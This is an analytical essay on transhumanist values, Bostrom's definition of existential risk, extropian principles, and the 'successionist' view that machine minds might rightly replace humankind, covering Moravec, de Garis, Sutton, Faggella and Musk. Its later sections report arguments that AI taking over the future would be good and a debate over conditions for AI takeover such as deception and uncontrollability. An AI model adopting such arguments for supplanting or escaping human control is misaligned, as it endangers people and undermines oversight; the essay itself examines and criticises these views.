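# Transhumanist views on the value of posthuman intelligence and their bearing on existential risk

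## Transhumanism, posthumans and existential risk

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, such as ageing, disease and the modest capacity of the human brain. Transhumanists expect that such technology could one day produce posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of anyone now living. They disagree about what would make that future valuable. Some care most about the growth of intelligence, regardless of who or what has it, while others want posthuman life because it would be a better life for people. Critics give more weight to the continuation of humankind, or to the survival of people now alive. The disagreement matters in practice because several of the technologies that might produce posthumans, including machine intelligence, might also cause human extinction.

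### From Huxley's essay to an academic subject

The best-known early use of the word is in *Transhumanism* (1957; 2015 reprint), a short essay by the British biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO. Huxley described humankind as the "managing director" of evolution on Earth, a job it had not asked for and could not refuse, and which consisted of realizing human possibilities as fully as possible. He proposed to do this through better towns, better education, techniques of spiritual development, and a population policy that put "quality of people" before quantity. These methods were mild by later standards, though the phrase "quality of people" reads less innocently given his long commitment to eugenics. He summed up the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". But a few lines later he looked forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is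 from that of Peking Man, whom palaeontologists assign to another species, *Homo erectus*. From the beginning, then, it was unclear how far people can change and still be people.

The modern sense of the term dates from 1990, when the philosopher Max More applied it to philosophies of life that seek, through science and technology, "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More reports that he and his circle arrived at the word independently and learned of Huxley's essay only years later. Unlike Huxley, who had written about man, More wrote about intelligent life in general. He regarded human nature as one point along an evolutionary pathway and thought people owed it no allegiance. He also broke with the humanist reliance on education and culture, and wanted people to apply technology directly to their own bodies and brains.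 More founded extropianism, a strand of transhumanism that prizes open-ended growth in intelligence, lifespan and freedom. Its name comes from "extropy", a word his collaborator Tom Bell coined for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

Extropianism spread through a magazine that More and Bell launched in 1988, an institute, a series of conferences and, above all, a mailing list. In those years it was strongly libertarian and had a reputation for oddity. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later worked at Oxford, wanted a form of transhumanism that universities could take seriously. In 1998 he and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), a participant's account, describes the aim as a more mature movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics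 had seen in its early gatherings. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Its founders already had different priorities, with Pearce chiefly wanting to abolish suffering in all animals and Bostrom stressing the exploration of ways of living that human biology now rules out.

Transhumanism's mood changed as the movement became more academic. More recalls that early discussions focused on the positive because transhumanists first had to persuade people that radical change was plausible. As this came to seem more plausible, attention moved to what could go wrong. Bostrom's paper defining existential risk appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the association had founded as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Concern about the end of intelligent life therefore developed partly among transhumanists, who hoped that such life would one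 day be very different.

### Posthumans, superintelligence and uploading

Writers have used "posthuman" in several incompatible ways. This section uses the definition in Bostrom (2008), *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, where a posthuman is a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technological means. Bostrom considers three such capacities and illustrates them with a person who has just turned 170. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive, and the 170-year-old feels stronger than ever. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the understanding of music or mathematics. The 170-year-old speaks a language, descended from English, that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could think. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly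 to events and other people. The 170-year-old finds joy in every day and is still ready to sympathize with those who suffer misfortune.

Under Bostrom's 2008 definition, a being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Someone who was still fully healthy and active at 170, with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods, would qualify. Being posthuman does not imply having a good life, and Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, just as some human lives are. In 2002 he had described posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become". The 2008 definition, read literally, depends only on what a being can do, so a mind that engineers wrote from scratch could satisfy it as well as a person who had grown into one. Much of the argument among transhumanists is about whether that difference in origin matters.

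Superintelligence means a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one to arrive suddenly, which *A History of Transhumanist Thought* reproduces. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The premise implies that the first machine could out-design people, but it does not establish how fast the later rounds would go. Transhumanists have long disagreed about whether to expect any abrupt change.

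Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. In Bostrom's history, technicians would first scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue into microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, add computational models of the different types of cell, and run the result on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, the mind would exist as software, with its memory and personality intact, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) mentions as attractions that an upload could keep back-up copies of itself and travel as information at the speed of light.

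The hope of uploading minds rests on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. If functionalism is right, any material that can support those relations, including silicon, can have mental states. Max More reports that most transhumanists accept some version of functionalism. They still disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether the person scanned would survive.

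### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines existential risk in terms of a danger's scope, meaning how many people it threatens, and its intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. Genocide is terminal for its victims but, on this scale, local. An existential risk is both global and terminal, threatening to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would be horrible, but neither meets the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

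The second half of the definition makes existential risk much broader than extinction. Only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk consists of sudden extinction. If the human species survived for a million years in good biological health but could never again advance beyond primitive farming, that would still count as a disaster.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is unclear in two ways. First, it refers to intelligent life and does not mention the human species, yet Bostrom goes on to explain that an existential risk is one that imperils humankind as a whole. The two descriptions cover the same events unless some other intelligence could take over from humans. Second, the definition depends on the word "potential", which must mean potential for something good, and people disagree about what is good. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can classify certain outcomes without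 knowing what is "desirable". He raised the possibility of defining that word with special reference to the people now alive, but declined to settle the matter.

Philosophers would describe what he left unsettled as a choice between impersonal and person-affecting views. An impersonal view counts the good of everyone who might ever exist, while a person-affecting view counts only what is good or bad for particular people, here those alive now. *Transhumanist Values* illustrates the difference with a choice between letting the world's six billion people (the figure in 2003) go on living, and killing them all instantly and painlessly while six billion very similar new people take their places. On an impersonal view that considers only the quantity and quality of lives, the two outcomes are about equally good, because there are as many people as before and they live about as well. On a person-affecting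 view, the replacement is a calamity, because six billion people lose the rest of their lives and the happiness of the new people makes up for none of that loss.

Bostrom firmly rejects the replacement, writing that human beings "are not disposable". This does not by itself refute the impersonal view, because he objects to six billion involuntary deaths, and someone who evaluates outcomes impersonally may also hold that mass killing is wrong whatever it produces. A case in which a natural accident does both the killing and the replacing isolates the question of value. Nobody commits a wrong in that case, but the two views still differ on how much worse the world has become.

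If six billion people die and no newcomers replace them, the outcome is no worse on the person-affecting view than if they had been replaced, because the same people suffer the same loss. It is much worse on the impersonal view, because the loss now includes the replacements and all the generations that might have come after them.

### The two things "human extinction" can mean

The phrase "human extinction" covers both versions of that case. It can mean that the species ends without leaving descendants, thinking machines or any further civilization, or that it ends and other minds carry on. Bostrom touched on the distinction in a 2002 aside about cinema, asking when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly died out "without being replaced by some other civilization".

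An empty Earth hardly divides the parties at all. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone next year. The growth of intelligence on this planet stops, and no posthuman will ever live. Humankind is gone, and eight billion people have died before their time. Somebody who cares about the far future will put the loss higher than somebody who counts only the present population, but they have no reason to quarrel over whether to deflect the asteroid. (A few pessimists, Schopenhauer among them, have thought it better not to exist; Bostrom's account of extinction as a disaster assumes that they are wrong.)

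Humanity could also go extinct but leave intelligent successors, and this could happen in very different ways. People might freely enhance or upload themselves over generations until no biological humans remained, without anyone having died unwillingly. Or a machine might kill everyone in an afternoon and go on to build its own civilization. Both histories end with no humans and plenty of intelligence, but few people would regard them as equally good or bad.

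The definition of existential risk settles little here, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. He imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. He lists this among the ways Earth-originating intelligent life could go extinct, but the machine originated on Earth, is by hypothesis far more intelligent than any human, and is still running. Perhaps it does not count as life, or has no experiences and so no good of its own. Or perhaps what perished was something other than intelligence. Bostrom also lists flawed superintelligence among outcomes where a posthuman world arises but realizes very little of what would have been desirable, which suggests the latter reading. Judging whether such a future is a catastrophe, a disappointment or a triumph requires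 saying what was worth preserving.

If what matters is the growth of intelligence, a civilization of machines could carry on everything of value even if no humans remained. Those who want a posthuman flourishing that grows out of human values would first ask what the new minds care about and what their lives are like. People whose concern is humankind, or recognisable descendants who carry on its life and attachments, would count its replacement by minds without that continuity as a loss, however intelligent those minds were. Anyone who puts the people now alive first would judge the same event by whether those people died in it, lived out their lives alongside it, or became posthuman themselves.

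## The extropian case for the growth of intelligence

The best-developed argument for valuing the growth of intelligence comes from extropianism. Max More set out the philosophy in a short manifesto, the Extropian Principles, which he revised repeatedly until 2003 and finally renamed the Principles of Extropy. Intelligence comes first among the things to seek from the early versions to the last, but over the years he took more care to say that he did not want growth for its own sake.

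### From "boundless expansion" to "perpetual progress"

For most of the 1990s the first principle was Boundless Expansion. In the August 1992 version, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, it meant seeking more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan, the removal of natural and social limits on the individual, and "infinite existence". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness" but kept the ambition to expand into the universe. Of the other four principles, self-transformation meant improving one's own mind, body and character, and dynamic optimism meant confidence that leads to action. Intelligent technology meant using science to overcome inherited limits. Spontaneous order meant preferring decentralized coordination, above all through the free market, to central planning.

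*The Extropian Principles* 3.0 (More, 1998) renamed the first principle Perpetual Progress. More (2000) explained on the extropian mailing list that the old name had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake", as if extropians meant to "pave over the universe". The new name stressed improvement. Another member had suggested that he was bowing to political correctness, a suggestion he found "quite annoying".

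The new name at first changed little of the content. The 1998 summary of Perpetual Progress still ended with "expanding into the universe and advancing without end". More (2003) did not substitute the milder "growing in healthy directions without bound" until version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy*. The politics changed sooner. In 1996 More foresaw a move away from tribalism, feudalism and democracy towards power shared among autonomous agents in a market. By 1998 he had replaced spontaneous order with a principle of open society, which favoured free speech, experiment and the rule of law, and he disclaimed any attachment to particular economic structures. He also added self-direction and rational thinking, for a total of seven principles. The slogan "Forward! Upward! Outward!" lasted until 1998, and in 2003 More replaced it with a proposal to try again with a fresh approach.

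### Why intelligence comes first

The Principles contain most of the material for an argument that intelligence should grow, though More never set it out formally. They open with a history in which mindless matter gives rise to self-replicating molecules, then to brains, and finally to creatures that can learn by experiment. In this account, progress sped up sharply once people could think in concepts and apply science to their own condition, and More wanted to "sustain and quicken" it. He described science and technology as disciplined forms of intelligence that are indispensable to achieving people's noblest values.

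Extropians argue that greater intelligence improves the prospects of nearly every other good, including goods that nobody has yet imagined. Whatever people turn out to value, somebody has to discover it, produce it and keep it safe, and these tasks take intelligence, as do curing a disease and noticing an asteroid in time. They see no reason to think the present human level is sufficient, since it is a product of natural selection, which favoured brains only for helping their owners to reproduce. If it was good that our ancestors became intelligent enough to practise medicine, it would be good for their descendants to become more intelligent still, and the same reasoning will apply again when they have.

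Warmth, play and affection do not require much intelligence, and many animals enjoy them, so the first step is too strong if it means that every good depends on intelligence. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that intelligence helps to protect these goods. Animals cannot protect what they enjoy against rare, very large dangers like the one that killed off the dinosaurs. A species that can do so has a far better chance of keeping both its simple and its sophisticated pleasures.

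A more serious difficulty is that a capacity useful for nearly every purpose is also useful for bad ones. Intelligence helps a torturer as much as a doctor. Max More seems to have recognized this, because he consistently called for wisdom alongside intelligence and included ethical improvement in self-transformation. With those additions, the argument supports the growth of intelligence in beings with decent aims much more than it supports the growth of intelligence regardless of aims.

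The lack of a natural stopping point also doesn't show that growth should never stop. Even if nothing is special about the present level of intelligence, at some higher level a further increase might do more harm than good. The phrase "healthy directions" in the 2003 text implies that some directions are unhealthy, and identifying those requires a standard other than growth.

The history of life cannot supply that standard. When extropians were discussing new names for the first principle, More (1996) rejected "evolution", agreeing with another member of the list that the word is value-neutral. His own account of the ascent from molecules to minds is value-neutral in the same way, since it explains how intelligence arose but gives no reason to think that more of it would be better. More added that judgement himself when he wrote of advancing evolution to "new peaks", because the word "peaks"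 implies that higher is better.

The argument also leaves open whose intelligence should grow. More's reading list for extropians prominently included *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. But More warned that he did not fully agree with every book on the list, and he himself expected people to merge with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis".

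### An end or a means?

Some passages suggest that More saw intelligence as the point of the whole process. In 1998 he described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Here intelligence is what develops, and humanity is one form it takes. He dropped the sentence in 2003 but still placed present-day humans between an animal past and a posthuman future.

Elsewhere More denied that his philosophy had a single aim. In the 2000 message about the name change, he said its principles came from a network of connected ideas, not from "a hierarchy derived from some ultimate value". He thought of them as attractors rather than axioms, since people might be drawn to them from many starting points instead of deducing them from one. Three years later he called extropy "only" a metaphor for everything that "contributes to our flourishing". On that account, intelligence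 matters because of what it does for a person's life.

A case in which More's values conflict can test these statements. Suppose a government could double everyone's intelligence with a compulsory and harmless medical treatment. Someone who valued only the growth of intelligence would have a strong reason to support this. More's principles forbid it, because he rejected coercion for the supposed "good of the whole" and his principle of self-direction leaves individuals free to decide how to change, or whether to change at all.

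Someone who valued only intelligence could still defend freedom as the most effective way to produce it. Some of More's writing fits this view, such as his argument that better ideas emerge where people can criticize and experiment, and that central command hinders discovery. But he also respected self-direction because other people have "their own lives, purposes, and values", a reason that would still hold if compulsion proved effective at producing intelligence.

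More's commitment to indefinite life also counts against the single-value reading. A civilization could become steadily more intelligent by letting each generation die and replacing it with a cleverer one, roughly as evolution has done. But he wanted the same individuals to keep living and improving. This assumes that a person can survive very deep changes, a question he took up in his doctoral thesis.

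More therefore sees intelligence as part of a good life and the chief means to the rest of it, but he does not let it override the other parts. An extropian who keeps the first principle and cares little for the others could treat intelligence as the one central value, and More's text allows for this because he left readers free to reject any principle separately. That view fits Moravec and the later defenders of machine successors even better. David Wood, a British futurist and transhumanist, complained in *Transhumanism freed from the fantasies* (2018) that critics wrongly attribute the goal of "maximising intelligence" to transhumanism as a whole, though he conceded that some transhumanists do have that goal.

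More's principles protect persons and their choices, but do not require that the human species continue. A machine that killed everyone would violate these principles however intelligent it was, because it would have destroyed people who were directing their own lives. But if people freely and gradually became posthuman, the human species could end without any violation of the principles.

### Could anyone measure extropy?

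In 1996 More defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", and extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Lyle Burkhead (1996), a member of the mailing list, asked, "Measure? in what units?" He also asked why anyone should increase these things. He could see the point of more intelligence, but questioned the value of more experience regardless of what it was like.

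More (1996) replied the next day and conceded several points. People might be able to measure some components of extropy exactly, he wrote, but extropy as a whole "is not a thing that can be measured scientifically", and "measure" was perhaps the wrong word. Extropy was also not strictly the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, although journalists often took it that way; The Observer (1995) had said that extropians were devoted to fighting entropy. More had also decided to drop "experience" from the definition, because he had meant extropic kinds of experience and saying so would have made the definition partly circular. Anders Sandberg (1996), another member, thought it too early to quantify extropy when theorists were still struggling to define complexity. He objected to treating intelligence as a substance that could be added to a brain, since it is an ability to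 think and act well.

By 2003 the definition had four main components, which were intelligence, functional order, vitality, and the capacity and drive for improvement. Anyone who wanted to measure extropy in this sense would need a scale for each of them that worked for a person, a company and a civilization alike. No such scale exists even for intelligence, where the familiar tests mostly rank human beings against one another. They would then have to combine the scores. The simplest index is a weighted sum,

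E = aI + bO + cV + dC,

where I, O, V and C are the scores for the four components and a, b, c and d are the weights. No experiment could reveal the weights, because they express how much intelligence is worth relative to, say, vitality. Without them, one can rank two systems only when one of them does at least as well as the other on every component.

Measuring the extropy of a whole world also requires choosing whether to add up its inhabitants' scores, average them, or take only the highest. A planet with ten billion ordinary people might have a higher total than a planet with one superintelligence, but a lower average. Whether replacing humankind with a machine would increase extropy therefore depends on which measure is used, and More did not specify one.

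The vagueness of extropy also exposes it to the objection that something orderly but mindless could rank highly. The 1998 definition referred to the "order" of any "system", and a crystal is a very orderly system. In a weighted sum, enough order could make up for a complete lack of intelligence, so a big enough crystal would outrank a person. More's later wording excludes crystals, because it covers only living or organizational systems and requires functional order. An ant colony might still rank highly, and so might an automated factory that nobody has any use for. One could exclude the factory too by multiplying the components instead of adding them, so that a zero for any component would make the whole score zero. But we would be changing the formula because we already know which systems we do not want at the top.

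The best available reply is that extropy was never supposed to rank anything. If it is a metaphor for what contributes to our flourishing, a crystal has no extropy, because crystals do not flourish. This reply is consistent with what More wrote in 1996 and 2003, and it answers the objection. But it makes the argument depend entirely on the idea of flourishing, so extropy can no longer explain why intelligence is good or how to weigh it against freedom and long life. The reply also does not resolve the hardest example, a machine that is highly intelligent, well organized and constantly improving but has no experiences. Whether such a machine could flourish depends on what flourishing is, which the Principles do not define.

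### The proactionary principle

Extropians did not deny that powerful technologies are dangerous. More wrote in 2003 that developing them cautiously "makes sense", but that people should not cringe before the unfamiliar. He mainly feared that caution would be one-sided. In its strict form, the precautionary principle requires regulators to hold back a new technology until its developers have shown it to be safe. More (2006) objected in a talk that this rule treats human inventions more harshly than natural hazards and lacks proportion.

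His alternative was the proactionary principle, which grew out of a summit held by the Extropy Institute. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, dates the first draft to 2004 and a revision to 2005. The principle begins from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In the almost-final text of *The Proactionary Principle* that More circulated for comment, decision-makers have to count lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects". If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year and regulators delay it for five years, the 50,000 deaths belong in the calculation, along with any deaths that the extra testing prevented. (Applied to ageing and to the whole world's population, this kind of sum produces enormous numbers.)

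This is hard to fault as a correction to careless regulation. A regulator who counts only the harm done by new products will approve too few of them, because patients who die waiting for a treatment get little publicity. Existential risk is harder to fit in, partly because the extropian defence of risk-taking is strongest when the danger falls on the person who chooses it. In More's view, individuals should be free to judge the risks of self-experimentation and take responsibility for the outcome. Someone who tries an untested drug can do that, but nobody can take responsibility in the same way for a technology that might kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the experiment. More's text may have room for this distinction, since in 2003 he amended his rejection of coercion to except "the realm of self-protection", an exception he had not made in 1996 or 1998.

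Two rules in More's *The Proactionary Principle* can also conflict. Its triage component gives precedence to "known and proven threats" over hypothetical risks, while another rule calls for measures proportionate to the probability and magnitude of what might happen. The two rules will often agree on pesticides or medicines, but they conflict over an unprecedented catastrophe, which remains hypothetical until it happens and may be too large to ignore even at a low probability.

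Applying the proactionary principle also requires an estimate of the loss. Suppose that waiting would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from p to q, that the catastrophe would cause a loss of size L, and that waiting would forgo benefits of size C. Waiting is worthwhile if (p − q) × L is greater than C. More rightly insists on including C in the comparison, but L depends on what people think the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who counts every future generation will set L vastly higher than someone who counts only people now alive. For someone who thinks the growth of intelligence is all that matters, and who expects the machines to carry on, L may be close to zero. All three could accept the principle and agree on every probability, yet give different advice.

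### More and Wood on advanced AI

More applied this way of thinking to AI in his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. Wood (2023) responded in a blog post, *The rise of AI*. According to Wood, More wanted people to look beyond the danger of advanced AI and consider how wonderful its benefits might be. Wood agreed about the benefits but disagreed with More on three points.

Wood first objected that More had left humanity only two choices, to stop out of fear or to hurry towards the benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river, and who can look for a better crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or plunging in. This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats caution as abandonment. But building a bridge takes time, so Wood's proposal would still delay the benefits, and More would want him to take that loss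 into account.

They also disagreed about how to estimate the risk. Borrowing from the writer Rohit Krishnan, More listed eight conditions that he said must all hold for AI to threaten humanity's existence. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (able to pursue goals on its own), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. He multiplied the probabilities and got a very small number. Wood replied that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, such as through hacking, design flaws or unexpected interactions between systems, so one should add probabilities instead of multiplying them.

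Multiplying probabilities is the right method for a single chain of events, but the result is very sensitive to the figures. If eight independent conditions each have an even chance of holding, the probability that all hold is 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 43 per cent. The conditions in More's list are also unlikely to be independent. An AI that can improve itself would probably be harder to control, so assuming the first condition should raise the probability of the second. Some of the conditions do not look necessary either. Several AI systems could do as much damage as a single one, and a system need not deceive anyone if people have already handed it control.

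So Wood was right that the product of the probabilities for one scenario underestimates the total risk. Adding up the risks of all the scenarios slightly overestimates it, because more than one failure can occur. Four independent routes to catastrophe with a 5 per cent chance each give a combined risk of about 18.5 per cent, not 20. But the probability of each route still comes from multiplying the probabilities of its own conditions, and anyone who thinks every route is wildly improbable can add them up and remain unworried. Wood's correction removes More's reason for thinking that the risk must be tiny, but it does not show how large the risk is.

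The last disagreement was over regulation. Wood quoted More's complaint that precautionary rules forbid trial and error and so reduce learning. Wood accepted this for failures that cause local harm, from which people can recover and learn, but thought a different approach was necessary where a failure could mean ruin for everyone. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013), an academic comparison of the precautionary and proactionary principles, describes a similar division between people who would act and fix problems along the way and people who would resolve them beforehand. More has good reason to defend fixing problems along the way, which has served technology well, but it works only if people survive the failures.

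## The case for letting machine minds succeed humankind

Some writers accept, and a few welcome, a future in which humankind dies out and machine minds take its place. This is the successor view, which critics usually call successionism. Most of its supporters share the extropian hope that intelligence will keep growing, but they care less than Max More did about whether the same individuals live to enjoy it.

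### Moravec's children and de Garis's gods

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent machines as our descendants in everything except their genes. He predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years and would go on to surpass everything we know. Human culture had so far depended on human brains, he argued, and intelligent machines would end that dependence. He did not see this as a defeat. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him as saying he is "not as alarmed as many" because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He also described how people might join the machines' world by uploading their minds, though he expected that world to arrive whether or not anyone did so.

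Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, offered a much darker version in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, would be a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build one. "Cosmists" would want to, out of something close to religious awe, while "Terrans" would want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humankind. He thought the two sides would eventually fight a war that killed billions. His cosmists think that creating godlike beings is worth the risk of extinction. De Garis leaned towards their side, though he admitted that it troubled him.

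### Sutton and Faggella

The most eminent recent advocate is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards. At a conference in Toronto in June 2023, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In a July talk called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for succession and not to fear it.

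Sutton explained his reasons at more length in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divides the history of the universe into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people replicate without understanding how they work. Engineers who understand how an intelligence works can change it deliberately, and the machines they design will be able to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of their part in this transition. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more willing to see it change. But he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that change should be voluntary.

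Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, argues that advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that, in words reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". It must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, a biologist's term for self-creation that he uses to mean the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience and value. A successor with both traits could discover goods that people cannot imagine. On the page for his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, Faggella describes the series as exploring the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

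His definition is less informative than it looks, because almost anyone could agree to prefer a being so good that they would gladly prefer it. The two traits add some content, but engineers can test only one of them, whether a machine keeps learning. There is no accepted test for whether it is conscious. The definition also does not specify who "you" are, and a machine that its builders would gladly put in charge might horrify everyone else.

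### A symposium in New York and a post by Elon Musk

Faggella has also brought sympathisers together at symposia on the worthy successor. He held one at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. In Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he says he did so because the big AI laboratories know that their work is "likely to end humanity" but have no incentive to discuss it. In September 2025 he held another, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

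Faggella told the New York audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether a better torch should carry it. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should let AI work out how to merge with humans and then "take it off the leash", although only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would therefore live on.

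Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with staff of think tanks that help shape American AI policy, and she concludes that this "is not a fringe view". Her account is good evidence that some people who build AI hold the view and will express it in private, but much weaker evidence of how many do. Attending did not imply agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool, and some of the others were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

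Elon Musk's public remarks have moved in the same direction. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable. A bootloader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) explains, is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main software. Samuel recounts that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In April 2025 Musk repeated his prediction without saying he hoped it was wrong. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) quotes a post from around the beginning of October 2026 in which he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

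Mother Jones takes Musk to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all", which goes beyond what he wrote. A bootloader stops running once its work is done, but the computer does not necessarily delete it, and the post does not mention what should happen to people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still expresses concern about AI safety. But he now describes as a success something he once hoped would not happen, without saying what the superintelligence would have to be like.

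### Permissible, good on conditions, or simply good

Some defenders of succession hold only the permissive view that letting machines take over would not be wrong. Others hold the conditional view that succession would be good if the successor had certain qualities, or the unconditional view that it would be good whatever the successor was like.

The AI researcher on the balcony in New York was permissive, since he was "okay with" human extinction but did not claim to look forward to it. Page was at least permissive, if Samuel's brief account is right. Sutton goes further and wants people to welcome succession, but he does not think every version of it would be good, so his considered view is closer to the conditional one.

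Faggella and the philosopher Derek Shiller openly hold the conditional view. Shiller's condition is that the machines live significantly better lives than we do. Moravec's position is loosely similar. His optimism depended on the machines being made in our image, but he did not set a test for them to pass.

Hardly anyone defends the unconditional view in its literal form, which would mean approving of a mindless factory that had covered the Earth. De Garis's cosmists come close, since they would build artilects without knowing what the machines would care about, but they require the machines to be immensely intelligent. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, comes closer in some of his writing. He says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a manifesto that Kulveit quotes, Verdon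 claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into more entropy, and he wants to help this process along. His criterion does not mention happiness or consciousness, so a large enough wildfire would seem to score well on it.

Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. The first claim is easy to accept, but it does not imply the second. Anyone who holds the conditional view should accept this complaint, because a successor that fails the conditions would take the future that a worthy one could have had.

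### Are intelligent machines our children?

Moravec's image suggests an argument from descent:

1. Parents should be glad if their children surpass them, outlive them and inherit the world.
2. Intelligent machines would be humanity's children.
3. Therefore humanity should be glad if intelligent machines surpass it, outlive it and inherit the world.

The second premise depends on what makes a machine our child. Being made by people is not enough, since people also made nerve gas and nobody would be proud if it outlasted us. Moravec was thinking of cultural inheritance, and today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, fit his description better than anything that existed in 1988. But a machine can absorb what people have written without coming to care about what they care about, just as a con artist can learn to write exactly like his victim by studying her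 letters. Learning to imitate us in this way would not make a machine our child.

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to regard them as alien and be horrified. If it really is a choice, it cannot support the conclusion. Someone who chooses to see the machines as alien has made no mistake, and has as much reason to be horrified as Sutton has to be proud. His history of the universe also fits poorly with calling the machines our children. He thinks machines mark a new stage because people design them, whereas children come from replication, which he assigns to the stage now ending.

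The first premise is plausible for ordinary families partly because of facts that might not hold for machines. Children rarely kill their parents, and one couple's children do not prevent the neighbours from having any. Parents also care how their children turn out. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they were our descendants. He thought people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton questioned whether there are any values everyone accepts, but he did not object to teaching general principles.

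The philosopher John Danaher makes a gentler argument about descent in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, in part because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial offspring, but not to prefer them to biological descendants, who would also live on after us. It would matter most if humankind were going to die out anyway. If a disease had made everyone infertile, for example, people might reasonably find comfort in leaving behind machines that knew their music and cared about some of the same things. The descent argument shows that such an ending would be better than an empty Earth, as long as the resemblance was real, but not that anyone should bring that ending about.

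### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Page's accusation of speciesism suggests an argument from impartiality, the idea that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them:

1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of a morally irrelevant trait, such as race.
2. Belonging to the human species, or being made of flesh, is also morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore it would be wrong to give a machine's interests less weight than a human's similar interests.
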